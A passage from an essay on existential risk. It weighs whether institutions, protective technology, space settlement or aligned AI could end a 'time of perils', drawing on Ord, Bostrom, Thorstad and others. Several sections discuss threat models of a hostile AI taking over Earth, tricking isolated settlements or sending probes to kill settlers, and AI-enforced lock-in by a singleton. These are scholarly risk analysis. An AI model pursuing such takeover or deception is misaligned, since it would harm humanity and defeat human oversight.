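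Ord counts an inescapable dystopia as an existential catastrophe, so a permanent world tyranny would be one of the disasters these measures are meant to prevent. The effect of this risk depends on whether it lasts. Suppose a world government reduces all other risk to 0.01% a century after two centuries. If it has a 10% chance of becoming a permanent tyranny when it is founded, and none afterwards, the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth falls from 160v to about 144v. If the chance is instead 1% in every century, the value falls to 1.6v.

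Bostrom also describes narrower measures. Governments could let a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order instead of letting anyone buy a synthesis machine, and laboratories could check the backgrounds of their staff. These steps carry little risk of tyranny. They would mainly help while a dangerous technique still required special equipment and training, and that period might last only a few years.

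Waiting for a clear warning is risky too, because international agreements can take decades and a newly published discovery might leave only days or hours to respond. Bostrom therefore considers building a surveillance system in advance and leaving most of it switched off. He admits that even an unused system would make oppression more likely, because a later government could turn it on.

### Nuclear arms control

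Nuclear weapons are a good test of how institutions respond to an obvious danger, because governments on both sides of the Cold War accepted that the danger was real. The number of warheads peaked at about 70,000 in the mid-1980s. By January 2026 it was about 12,187, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), a fall of 83%. Treaties have also helped limit the number of nuclear-armed countries to nine, whereas President Kennedy feared in 1963 that there might be 15 to 25 by the 1970s.

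Risk hasn't necessarily fallen as much as the number of warheads. Between 2,100 and 2,200 are still on high alert, and an accident or a misjudged crisis could start a war however many remain. The decline in warheads also seems to be ending. The total has shrunk mainly because Russia and the United States have been dismantling retired warheads, and that work is slowing. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimates that the number available for military use rose by about 130 in the year to January 2026, to 9,745. SIPRI expects the overall total to start rising in the coming years.

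The last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, New START, expired on 5 February 2026. According to RFE/RL, it allowed each country 1,550 deployed strategic warheads but did not limit shorter-range weapons or China's forces. Inspections had stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended the treaty in February 2023. In September 2025 Russia offered to observe the main limits for another year without verification. President Trump told a reporter that this sounded like a good idea, but according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, he apparently did not respond before the deadline.

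For the first time in decades, no binding agreement limits the two largest nuclear arsenals. No negotiations were under way in February, according to the Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* (2026). Arms Control Today's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* explains that the American government wants a new treaty that covers all Russian nuclear weapons and deals with China's growing arsenal. China has about 620 warheads and is adding them faster than any other country.

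The limits may still survive informally for a while. Russian officials said they would keep to them as long as the United States did, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russia's Nuclear Weapons*. India and Pakistan also took steps to avoid escalation when they fought briefly in May 2025, even though India attacked Pakistani bases that probably have nuclear roles. In May 2026, however, members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended a third review conference in a row without agreeing on a final document.

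### Germs and the ozone layer

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans biologicalweapons entirely but has no system for checking compliance. The Soviet Union joined it and then secretly built an enormous biological weapons programme, which President Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992. Governments spent much of the 1990s negotiating a verification system, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspections would miss cheats and expose commercial secrets. Both problems are real, because a laboratory that makes vaccines can look much like one that makes weapons.

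The ozone treaty has worked far better. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, only two years after British scientists reported the hole over Antarctica. Countries have since phased out about 99% of the substances it controls. According to the United Nations' 2022 scientific assessment, the ozone layer over most of the world should return to its 1980 condition by about 2040. The treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed outside it, and a later fund helped poorer countries pay for substitutes.

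Cheating was also easy to detect, because CFCs mix into air that anyone can sample. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had started rising again. Researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell within a few years. Distant air samples would not reveal a secret biological weapons laboratory. CFCs also had little military value, so a government that gave them up had no reason to fear an attack by one that didn't.

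### The AI agreements of 2026

Agreements on AI have only just begun. On 25 September 2026, after a meeting between Trump and President Xi, the United States announced a channel for discussing AI incidents and a regular dialogue with China. Axios (September 2026), in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that the next exchange is due by November. The two governments have not agreed on limits, but talking can be a useful first step. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963 and signed their first limits on nuclear missiles nine years later. A similar delay may be much more dangerous with AI because the technology is changing so quickly.

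Four days after that announcement, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board (Associated Press, September 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Trump called it morally binding, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. On 4 October he chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force" (Gizmodo, October 2026, *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar*). Both agreements are too recent to have had a measurable effect on risk.

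### How large a fall institutions have achieved

International institutions are weakest where pessimists see the most danger. Ord attributes most of his estimate of total risk to engineered pandemics and AI, but the treaty on biological weapons has no inspectors, and the main agreements on AI are a few weeks old. Governments have had their clearest success with the ozone layer, which isn't among Ord's main risks, and they have decades of experience with nuclear weapons, which contribute little to his total.

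This history supports a partial fall in some dangers, but not a large and lasting fall in existential risk as a whole. The main obstacle is making the fall last, rather than making it fast enough. The number of nuclear warheads fell almost sixfold in about forty years. If every existential risk fell at that rate, the total would drop from 20% a century to 0.01% in about 175 years, which would be soon enough for the pessimist. But the pessimist also needs risk to stay low for thousands of centuries, and the decline in warheads is already close to reversing.

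## Whether protective technology and space settlement will make humanity safe

Good enough technology might protect humanity even if human institutions stay as weak as they are now. An air filter removes germs regardless of who is in government, and a self-sufficient town on Mars might survive a disaster that people on Earth failed to prevent. Carl Shulman, who thinks humanity is more likely than not to reach a state of very low risk, bases much of his case on such technology.

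### Shulman's reasons for expecting safety

In September 2022 Shulman gave seven reasons to think existential risk will probably approach zero within a few centuries if civilisation survives. The EA Forum's reference entry *Time of perils* reproduces them. Only two of the reasons strictly require AI that reliably serves human goals.

- Wealth and technology protect people from every kind of natural disaster.
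- Cheap and widespread detection, barriers and sterilisation protect them from diseases.
- Countries that stay out of a nuclear war can survive the nuclear winter.
- Small local supply chains let an economy regrow after a disruption.
- Settlements in space survive disasters that strike only one place.

Shulman states each reason in one line, without dates or costs. Ord's risk estimates for the next hundred years give a rough idea of how much danger the first four could remove.

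| Protection | Danger it would reduce | Ord's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Immunity to natural disasters | Asteroids, volcanoes and natural diseases | 1 in 10,000 |
| Defences against disease | Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Resilience to nuclear winter | Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Local production | Permanent collapse after some other disaster | No separate estimate |

Eliminating all the risk from nature, engineered pandemics and nuclear war would lower Ord's estimate of total existential risk from 16.7% to about 13.7%, assuming these risks are independent of the others. Most of the remaining risk comes from AI. A pessimist who accepts Ord's breakdown therefore can't expect these technologies to end the time of perils, though someone who fears engineered diseases more than AI could expect much more from them.

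### Surviving a dark sky

Volcanic eruptions, asteroid impacts and nuclear wars could all kill most people in the same way. Soot, dust or sulphur high in the atmosphere would block sunlight, and harvests would fail, perhaps for years. Large food stores, crops that tolerate cold, and ways of producing food without much sunlight would help against all three.

Shulman claims only that neutral countries could become immune to a nuclear winter. A war could then kill hundreds of millions of people without being an existential catastrophe, because the neutral countries would survive. But they would need enough food, or the means of producing it, before the war began. These preparations would not make a war less likely.

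For a pessimist, protection from natural risks is worth very little at first. Removing them all would lower Ord's total by less than a hundredth of a percentage point. Protection matters far more once people have dealt with the other dangers, because humanity can't reach Shulman's figure of one in a million without removing at least 99% of the natural risk. In Thorstad's formula, with a perilous period of two centuries, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 160v if the risk after that period is 0.01%, and about 16,000v if it is one in a million.

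Local production might help survivors recover from a disaster, though it wouldn't prevent one. A modern factory needs parts and materials from many countries, so it may be useless if trade stops. If small workshops could make most goods from local materials and stored designs, a collapse would be less likely to become permanent. Shulman's list doesn't mention that a machine able to make medicines from a downloaded design might also make weapons. Cheap local production could therefore increase the number of people able to cause a catastrophe.

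### Stopping engineered diseases

Defences against disease address the largest danger in the table, and they don't have to be perfect. Let R be the average number of people each infected person infects. An outbreak grows if R is above 1 and dies out if R is below 1. Suppose R is 3, clean air prevents half of all infections, and masks prevent half of the rest. R then falls to 0.75 (3 × 0.5 × 0.5), and the outbreak dies out.

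A more contagious disease needs more layers of protection. Measles has an R of about 15 in a population without immunity, and the same two measures would leave it at 3.75. Four measures that each halved infections would bring it just below 1.

Filters and ultraviolet lamps can work against a new germ before anyone has identified it, whereas a vaccine has to match its target and usually takes months or years to develop. Filters and lamps therefore give defenders an advantage against engineered diseases, as long as the equipment is already in place.

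Present equipment is far from Shulman's "cheap ubiquitous" protection. In 2025, researchers reported a randomised trial of ultraviolet lamps in the shared areas of four care homes in South Australia. The lamps made no clear difference to respiratory infections on the trial's main measure, although a secondary analysis found about 12% fewer. A 12% cut would lower an R of 3 only to about 2.6. But residents could still infect each other in their bedrooms, so the trial is weak evidence about the effect of cleaning the air in every room.

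Early detection looks more advanced. Researchers found measles virus in sewage collected in Houston on 7 January 2025, about ten days before the city's health department confirmed two cases in the same area. They were looking for known viruses, whereas an engineered virus might not resemble any of them.

Even a short warning can be useful. If infections double every three days, detecting a disease when one person in 10,000 has it, instead of one in 100, gives about twenty more days to respond. That is long enough to hand out masks from a stockpile, but not to develop a vaccine. A virus that spreads for months before causing symptoms would leave more time, if someone detects it in sewage or blood samples before symptoms appear.

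These defences have gaps. Filters don't stop a disease that spreads through food, water or insects, and mirror bacteria might survive in soil and infect crops as well as people. An attacker could also release several diseases at once. But preventing extinction requires protecting only enough people to rebuild, which is much easier than protecting everyone. If defences removed 99% of the danger that Ord expects from engineered pandemics, a risk of about 1 in 3,000 would remain, which is still about three times the 0.01% in the bottom row of Thorstad's table.

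### Running out of dangerous discoveries

New defences will be easier to maintain if, as Ord hopes, people eventually run out of dangerous technologies to discover. Bostrom calls a civilisation technologically mature once it has developed nearly every capability the laws of physics allow. In his metaphor of invention as drawing balls from an urn, such a civilisation would have drawn almost all of them.

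Technological maturity would end transition risk, because no important new technology would arrive, but state risk would remain, because people would still have the technologies they had already discovered. Suppose there are fifty dangerous technologies, each with a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe when it arrives and a 0.1% chance in every later century. The chance of surviving all fifty arrivals is about 36%, even ignoring the standing dangers that build up meanwhile. After the last arrival, the standing dangers add up to about 5% a century, so humanity would survive for about twenty more centuries on average. To bring that total down to 0.01% a century, people would have to reduce each standing danger to about 2 in a million.

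Timing is also a problem for the pessimist. If one of these technologies arrives each century, maturity is fifty centuries away, and Thorstad's table shows that safety after fifty dangerous centuries is worth almost nothing today. If all fifty arrive within two centuries, the perilous period is short, but the transition risk in each century is about 40%. Either way, the chance of surviving all fifty arrivals is 36%, so faster discovery helps only by giving ongoing dangers less time to cause a catastrophe.

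There is hardly any evidence about how many dangerous discoveries remain. In the EA Forum post *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, JordanStone (2025) listed 100 threats from space that could destroy the Earth and counted how many were discovered in each decade. The rate seems to have passed its peak, which might mean that few are left. But JordanStone notes that the same count would have looked more worrying in 1980, and that the rate could rise again if AI greatly speeds up science. The count also includes hazards such as exploding stars, so it is weak evidence about inventions. Biologists can still identify new dangers, as they recently did with mirror life.

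If Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is true, however, people may reach a devastating level of technology long before they run out of discoveries. Civilisations would then have to learn to control their inventions before they could reach technological maturity, so the pessimist can't use maturity to explain how they would learn.

### The case for living on several planets

Sagan concluded from the time of perils that "every surviving civilization is obliged to become spacefaring". The astronomer Milan Ćirković has defended the same view at length, and Elon Musk gives it as one of his main reasons for settling Mars. *High risk, low reward* cites all three. On a single planet, one disaster can kill everyone. If people live on many planets, each with its own government and way of life, humanity ends only if all the settlements fail.

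In *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, Ćirković describes the Earth's biosphere as a single system and argues that "uniqueness is always more fragile than multiplicity". He also argues that, because of natural disasters, humanity will survive on Earth for only a tiny fraction of the time the planet stays habitable. He gives the traditional estimate of 1 in 100 million per year for an asteroid that causes extinction, and says the largest volcanic eruptions are about twice as likely. If every such eruption also caused extinction, humanity would last a little over 30 million years on average. That is a small part of the hundreds of millions of years that Ord expects the Earth to remain habitable, but it is no reason to settle other planets soon.

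Space settlement could still lower the risk greatly if disasters in different settlements are independent. Suppose each settlement has a 20% chance of dying out in a given century, and survivors always rebuild lost settlements. The chance that all n settlements die out in the same century is then 0.2^n. This is 4% for two settlements and about 0.006% for six, which is lower than the lowest post-peril risk in Thorstad's table.

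But some causes could reach every settlement. Let c be the risk per century from such a shared cause, and let q be each settlement's own risk. The risk to humanity is then

c + (1 − c)q^n.

In every row of the next table, humanity would face a total risk of 20% if it had only one settlement. The rows differ only in how much of that risk comes from a shared cause.

| Risk from a shared cause | One settlement | Two | Five | Ten |
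|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 4% | 0.03% | 0.00001% |
| 0.1% | 20% | 4.1% | 0.13% | 0.1% |
| 2% | 20% | 5.3% | 2% | 2% |
| 10% | 20% | 11% | 10% | 10% |

If the shared risk is 10%, Ord's estimate for AI, settlements beyond the second add almost no safety. Ord doubts that space settlement would be enough to make humanity safe. In *The Precipice* he writes that the risks of disease, war, tyranny and bad values are partly correlated between planets, so a disaster on one makes a disaster on the others somewhat more likely. He thinks AI with goals hostile to ours would probably affect every planet.

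### Thorstad's reply and the problem of time

Thorstad accepts that settling other planets would greatly reduce natural risk, because an asteroid or a volcanic eruption is very unlikely to strike two planets in quick succession. Settlement might also help with climate change. But by Ord's estimates, removing both risks would lower total existential risk only from 16.7% to about 16.6%.

Thorstad doubts that a few nearby settlements would help much against the larger dangers. An AI powerful enough to take over the Earth could probably overcome colonists on Mars too, and people who had built a disease to kill everyone on Earth could send it to Mars. The second example is less convincing, because a small settlement that already controls its own air and quarantines visitors would be harder to infect than a city.

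Distances between stars could offer better protection. If nothing can travel faster than light, settlements several light years apart could have years to prepare for a disaster spreading from another star. Thorstad objects that humanity will need many millennia to settle other stars. At a 20% risk per century, the chance of surviving even five thousand years is about 1 in 70,000.

Settlements closer to Earth may also depend on it for a long time. One reader of the EA Forum pointed out that people on other planets will need technology at least as advanced as today's to stay alive, and might need to import equipment. If trade with Earth stopped, they could die too. Another replied that a settlement doesn't have to be fully independent to be useful, because it could outlast a nuclear winter or pandemic and then send people back to Earth.

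A refuge on Earth might protect humanity as well as a space settlement, at lower cost. JordanStone observes that almost none of the disasters that settlement guards against would leave Earth less habitable than Mars. After a nuclear war, for example, survivors would still have breathable air. A settlement's distance from Earth would help most against enemies who wanted to find and destroy the refuge, or against a disease that spread before anyone sealed it.

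### Isolated settlements

*Space settlement and the time of perils*, an April 2024 post by Matthew Rendall, argues that dangers shared between space settlements may not reach all of them. It concentrates on dangers that travel as information, such as hostile AI software, computer viruses or designs for a disease. Such information does harm only if someone receives it. Some groups would probably leave the Earth to escape its religions, politics or technology, and some might cut off communication to stay safe. If there were enough settlements, only a minority would have to survive for humanity to have a long future.

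Rendall thinks ten settlements within the solar system might be enough for at least some to isolate themselves. If each had an independent 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 65%. At 1% each, it would be just under 10%. But the chances probably wouldn't be independent, because an AI that found a way to trick one settlement might be able to trick the rest.

A hostile AI could also send an automatic probe to kill settlers instead of relying on messages. A commenter on Rendall's post argued that this would be far easier than sending the settlers. A present-day spacecraft can reach Pluto in about ten years, and settlements in such harsh places would be fragile. Rendall replied that an attacker would need strange motives to hunt down people who had cut themselves off, and that a settlement able to see a probe coming would have time to defend itself. The commenter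 answered that the same reasoning applies to remote islanders on Earth. An AI that wanted every available resource would have a reason to attack both the islanders and the settlers.

Rendall also suggests that some settlements might survive because they gave up modern technology or lost it in a disaster. This could work only on a planet where people can live without machines. No other planet in the solar system has breathable air, so such settlements would need a planet that people had already transformed or a suitable one around another star. His strongest candidates for isolation are therefore settlements with advanced technology, which would be the most capable of creating new dangers.

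### Settlement as a source of conflict

The political scientist Daniel Deudney argues in *Dark Skies* (2020) that expansion into space would raise existential risk. He expects weapons to be so destructive, relative to the size of the places where people live, that the solar system would be "like the Polynesian diaspora—with hydrogen bombs". He thinks beams from giant lasers could one day cross the inner solar system about as quickly as ballistic missiles now cross the Earth, although attacks over greater distances would be slower.

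Rendall answers that distance also removes reasons to fight. Bolivia and Bhutan don't go to war, presumably because they have little to do with each other, and barriers such as the Amazon may help explain why South America has had few wars between states. The argument is plausible for planets around different stars, but less so for settlements in the solar system that trade and compete for the same asteroids. Trade would make these settlements safer by giving them supplies, but it would also give them a reason to fight.

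The philosopher Émile Torres makes the more sweeping argument that settlers will evolve into many different species with incompatible cultures and live in constant fear of each other. Ćirković replies that Torres treats all distances alike. Messages take minutes or hours within the solar system and would take years to reach the nearest stars, which he compares to communication in ancient empires. Delays would reach thousands of years only across much of the galaxy. A settlement on Mars is therefore not enough to produce the constant fear that Torres predicts.

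Ćirković also expects beings who are no longer biological to stop being aggressive, because he thinks war comes from natural selection. This part of his reply is weaker, because he admits that different goals and ideologies can also cause conflict, and settlers without aggressive instincts could still fight over resources or attack out of fear.

### A galaxy of settlements

Even peaceful settlements could endanger each other by accident. A commenter on Rendall's post argued that some technologies may be impossible to defend against at any distance. If so, every new settlement adds another group that might create one, and a single mistake in one star system could end civilisation in all of them. JordanStone's post develops this argument, which applies the problem of many people being able to cause a catastrophe on a larger scale.

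Ord wrote in reply that he hadn't previously noticed how settlement would multiply the risk of accidents. He offered a simple model in which each planet has a 10% chance per century of destroying its own civilisation, and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying civilisation everywhere. Survivors can resettle a dead planet. The risk to humanity with n planets is then roughly

0.1^n + n × 0.000001.

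| Number of planets | Risk to all humanity per century |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 1% |
| 3 | 0.1% |
| 6 | 0.0007% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 million | 63% |

(The last figure allows for the chance of more than one such disaster in a century.) Risk is lowest at about six planets. Beyond that, extra settlements create more danger than they remove. Ord calls the model overly simple and its numbers arbitrary, but it shows that the first few settlements could lower the risk even if the next million would raise it.

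In Ord's model, each planet has a one-in-a-million chance per century of ending everything, so the expected total is at most about a million planet-centuries of life, however quickly people settle new planets. A thousand planets would last about a thousand centuries on average, and ten thousand would last about a hundred. Cubic growth in value depends on expansion through space. If the model is right, that expansion would shorten the future by the same factor that it increased the value of each century.

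Ord's suggested solutions mostly limit what settlements can do. Some might contain only machines that collect energy. In others, people might live with simple technology, or in virtual worlds where they couldn't affect anything outside. He also proposes a common constitution that would forbid hostile acts and advanced weapons. He doubts that risk grows with population the way it grows with the number of independent governments, since a well-run star system needn't be as dangerous as its most reckless citizen.

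### What physics allows

The danger from a galaxy of settlements depends on whether anyone can make something that spreads between stars and that no defence can stop. The next table gives some of JordanStone's guesses.

| Possible cause | Chance that physics allows it | Chance that it would end a galactic civilisation |
|---|---|---|
| Self-replicating machines | 100% | 75% |
| Vacuum decay | 50% | 100% |
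| Strange matter that converts ordinary matter | 20% | 80% |

Self-replicating machines are the least speculative, because living cells already copy themselves. Nobody has built a machine that could copy itself and travel between stars, but no known law of physics forbids one. It is much less clear whether one could destroy an advanced civilisation, because defenders could build similar machines and watch for an attack while it was still small. An attacker aiming a laser from far away has to predict where the target will be when the light arrives. A commenter cited an estimate that a laser's effective range against a target that can dodge is about one light-second, which is less than the distance to the Moon.

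Ćirković regards weapons that could destroy a galaxy as unreasonable speculation. Pulling apart the stars of the Milky Way would take as much energy as converting the mass of more than 3,000 suns into energy would release, and it would last at least ten million years. This is a good argument against the possibility of blowing up a galaxy, but an attacker could kill the galaxy's inhabitants without moving any stars.

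Vacuum decay is the hardest case to dismiss, because no defence seems possible. Physicists use "vacuum" for the lowest-energy state of space. If ours is only a local low point, like a hollow partway down a hillside, a disturbance could push a small region into a lower state. That region would expand at almost the speed of light and destroy everything it reached, with almost no warning. *Vacuum Decay*, a summary of an expert survey, reports an average credence of 46% that our vacuum is vulnerable in this way. Assuming it is, the experts' average credence that sufficiently advanced technology could trigger the decay was 19%. Multiplying the averages gives a chance of about 9% that such technology could trigger vacuum decay, but the respondents disagreed too much for this to be a consensus.

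The essay *Destroying the universe* explains that the Standard Model, the best-tested theory of particle physics, suggests our vacuum is probably not in the lowest-energy state. This conclusion assumes the theory holds at energies far beyond any experiment, and settling the question also requires a more precise measurement of a particle called the top quark. Theories that include quantum gravity suggest other ways the vacuum could decay, but there is even less evidence for these.

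One way to trigger vacuum decay would take less than a kilojoule of energy, but an enormous number of Higgs particles would have to converge in an almost perfectly coordinated pattern, and no known method comes close to producing it. The essay puts the chance that a very advanced civilisation could trigger decay by any route at about 25%, and considers it very unlikely with the resources of the solar system. Cosmic rays have struck the Earth throughout its history with collision energies up to about 50 times those of the largest present accelerator, so the next few generations of accelerators should be safe. This doesn't rule out the possibility that a distant civilisation could trigger decay with a more elaborate experiment.

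JordanStone's 50% is higher partly because JordanStone assumes that unlimited technology could bring about anything physics allows. Lukas Finnveden, a commenter, objected that physicists can describe a black hole far heavier than all the matter in the observable universe, but nobody could ever build one. Similarly, a lower vacuum state might exist with no way to reach it.

These probabilities don't compound from century to century, because they concern a fixed fact about physics. A 25% chance that vacuum decay would doom any galactic civilisation leaves a 75% chance that it wouldn't, so expansion could still be very valuable. In *What to do in a vulnerable universe*, JordanStone (2026) now leans towards thinking defenders have the advantage in space. The sequel puts the chance that some galaxy-wide danger is real at 20% to 70%, "depending on the day".

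If such a danger exists, people would have to agree on controls before settlers spread between stars, because orders and warnings would later take years to arrive. JordanStone considers limiting how much energy and matter each civilisation may own, with a central force powerful enough to stop any that exceed the limit. But according to the sequel, this force could become corrupt or cause the catastrophe itself. There is probably some time to look for a better arrangement. The 2025 post cites a median forecast on Metaculus, a prediction website, that the first crewed interstellar mission would leave in 2248. If the risk is 20% a century, as the pessimist believes, humanity has about a 61% chance of surviving until then.

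## Whether advanced AI will end the period of danger

Vaccines, air filters and towns on Mars would do little to reduce the risk from AI, which makes up more than half of Ord's total estimate. Shulman's two remaining reasons for expecting the world to become safer both involve AI. He thinks AI systems that share human goals will block threats from AI systems that don't, along with many other threats. He also expects the world to settle eventually into a stable arrangement. For instance, AI police systems might enforce a ban on weapons of mass destruction for billions of years.

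Many pessimists hope advanced AI will end the danger because they need existential risk to fall early, by a large amount, and for good. Growing wealth might take many centuries to lower the risk enough, and treaties can collapse within decades. Advanced AI might arrive within a few decades, act against every kind of human-made danger at once, and enforce the same rules indefinitely. It would then end the perilous period, even though it was also the greatest danger during it.

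*High risk, low reward* sets this argument aside in a footnote. Thorstad (2022) likewise criticises only arguments that "do not appeal to AI", and he told readers that year that support for the astronomical value thesis might end up depending largely on beliefs about AI. A pessimist can therefore accept his objections to the other arguments and still expect the risk to fall.

### The argument step by step

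Several people have contributed to the argument, which runs roughly as follows.

1. AI far more capable than any human will arrive soon.
2. Its arrival will either cause an existential catastrophe or leave humanity with aligned AI, meaning AI that reliably pursues the goals people intend.
3. Aligned AI can block hostile AI, find hidden weapons and enforce agreements.
4. It can also keep institutions stable for extremely long periods.
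5. So if humanity survives the arrival of such AI, existential risk will fall to a very low level and stay there.

Bostrom's version, in *Superintelligence*, relies on a single controlling power. He argued that the first project to build AI far beyond human ability might quickly pull so far ahead that nobody could resist it. It could then form a "singleton", a world order with one decision-making agency at the top. A singleton could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship or an AI system. With no rivals, it would have no reason to join an arms race, and it could stop anyone else from building dangerous weapons.

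This could happen without a war. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), an essay from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes how a company or a national project might gradually become something like a world government. The project's board would decide whose orders the AI obeys. If AI then did more than 99% of the world's work, the board would control nearly all the economy. It might hand power back to others, but only if it chose to.

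Holden Karnofsky reached a similar conclusion in the "most important century" series on his blog, Cold Takes. He argued that AI able to automate science could lead to very stable civilisations that fill the galaxy for billions of years. If such AI arrives this century, he thought there was at least a 25% chance that it would determine the distant future in this way. He later named the claim about stability as one of the weakest points in the series, and called his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy" in *Weak point in “most important century”: lock-in*.

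### How AI could keep an order stable

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman made the most detailed case for such stability in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do any mental work a human can. By Riedel's definition, as reported in *What is lock-in*, values are locked in when a singleton run by AGI holds them and they never change.

Human institutions change partly because people die. Their successors have other priorities, and later judges reinterpret the founding texts. AI systems needn't age, and an institution could store exact copies of the ones it started with. If a dispute about a rule's meaning arose in ten thousand years, officials could restart an original copy and ask it.

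Copies also protect against decay. Suppose an institution keeps five copies of its founding values in different places, and each copy has a 1% chance of being corrupted each year. Once a year, the institution compares the copies and repairs any that disagree with the majority. The chance that a majority is corrupted in any given year is about 1 in 100,000, or about 0.1% per century. With eleven copies, the chance per century is less than 1 in 20 million.

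Extra copies don't protect against a failure that affects all of them, such as a flaw in the original values or a computer virus that reaches every copy. Settlements in space would have the same problem if a disease spread to all of them. Nobody has run an AI institution for even a decade, so there is no record to show how often such failures would happen.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman claim only that AGI would make such an order technically possible, not that anyone will set one up. They think it could last millions of years, perhaps trillions, if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to create it and gave it the means to defend itself. A singleton could therefore come from a treaty as well as from one project suddenly pulling ahead.

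### Thorstad against the singularity

Whether one project could gain such a lead depends on how quickly AI improves. In the best-known scenario, AI systems design better AI systems, which design still better ones, until machines are thousands of times more intelligent than people. The singularity hypothesis is the idea that this will happen very quickly. Thorstad (2024) argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that it is improbable.

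Thorstad criticises a model of Bostrom's in which the growth of AI's intelligence keeps accelerating. Even if intelligence doubled every two years, a thousandfold increase would take twenty years. In Bostrom's model, it takes less than eighteen months, and intelligence approaches infinity in the eighteenth month. Growth of this kind rarely lasts. In 1960, a famous model of human population growth predicted that the population would become infinite in 2026.

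Thorstad gives five reasons for doubt. Since the claim is extraordinary, he asks for unusually strong evidence. The other reasons are more specific.

- Good ideas become harder to find. Drug companies produced more than forty approved drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s, after adjusting for inflation, but less than one in the 2000s.
- One slow step can hold back a whole process. If nine-tenths of the work became instantaneous and the rest took as long as before, the process would be only ten times faster.
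- Physical limits get in the way. The best computer chips already have parts only about ten times as wide as an atom, and new chip factories cost billions of dollars.
- More computing power brings much smaller gains in ability. The number of transistors on the best chips grew about 33 million times in fifty years, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess and weather forecasting, exponential growth in computing power has brought roughly steady gains.

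Thorstad also finds Bostrom's evidence for accelerating growth too weak. Bostrom suggested that computer capacity had kept doubling without any increase in the effort to improve it, which would mean that progress was getting easier. By one estimate, though, a doubling took chip makers eighteen times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971.

### Harder ideas, more researchers

The strongest reply is that progress can accelerate even though ideas get harder to find, as long as the number of researchers grows faster than the difficulty. AI could increase the number that quickly because people can copy it. In the next table, AI does all the research on improving AI, so each doubling of its ability also doubles the research effort. The first doubling takes twelve months.

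| Effort needed for each doubling, compared with the one before | Second doubling takes | Third | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times as much | 9 months | 7 months | 4 months |
| Twice as much | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Three times as much | 18 months | 27 months | 61 months |

Each doubling is harder than the last in every row, but progress speeds up in the top row. Thorstad's evidence about drugs and computer chips shows that difficulty grows, but not which row describes AI research.

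*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches a similar condition with a more detailed model: each gain in research ability must at least make up for the extra difficulty of the next one. A company can make fast progress by hiring more people and buying more chips, so fast progress is not evidence that AI has met this condition. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) finds that a literal singularity would require the time between generations to shrink so fast that infinitely many fit into a finite period, and their gains to add up without limit. This is probably physically impossible, but AI could transform the world without becoming infinitely capable.

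The table leaves out Thorstad's bottlenecks. AI researchers have to run experiments, which use scarce computing power. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) explains that an explosion depends on whether extra thinking can replace extra experiments. If it can't, a million AI researchers would spend most of their time waiting for chips, and the explosion would stall.

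Other critics defend a weaker hypothesis. In *Rebooting the singularity* (2025), Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson argue that AI could be nearly as dangerous without such extreme growth. Thorstad told the podcast Into AI Safety in October 2025 that people who put "weak" in front of the singularity hypothesis are making an entirely different claim, and that he wouldn't let them "opt out of saying what they said". He is right that the claim has changed, but the new one may still be true. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* takes a middle position, arguing that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable but that changes large and rapid enough to matter for safety are credible.

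### What AI contributed to research in 2026

One of Thorstad's challenges now has a partial answer. In 2024 he wrote that nobody had offered a plausible measure of intelligence that grows exponentially. METR, which tests AI systems, measures the length of tasks they can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) found that this length had doubled about every three months since 2024, and about every seven months over the whole period since 2019. But a system that completes tasks twice as long isn't necessarily twice as intelligent, and METR considers measurements above sixteen hours unreliable with its present tasks.

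AI companies also report that their systems do much more of the work of building AI than before. Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company adopted in May, up from a few per cent before February 2025. In September it added that, according to ratings by its own models, Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. OpenAI claims in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) to have built an "automated research intern" for well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But people still choose what to study, and Help Net Security reported that they had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

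An independent test by Kirgis and colleagues, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), was less encouraging. They gave AI agents research questions from unpublished work. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both of the agents' results.

In their own assessments, AI developers have so far found no sustained doubling in the overall pace of AI progress. The research organisation Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities has also grown steadily, by about 14 points a year since September 2024. This is compatible with the reports about code, because if programming took 40% of a researcher's time and AI made it instantaneous, the research would go only about 1.7 times as fast.

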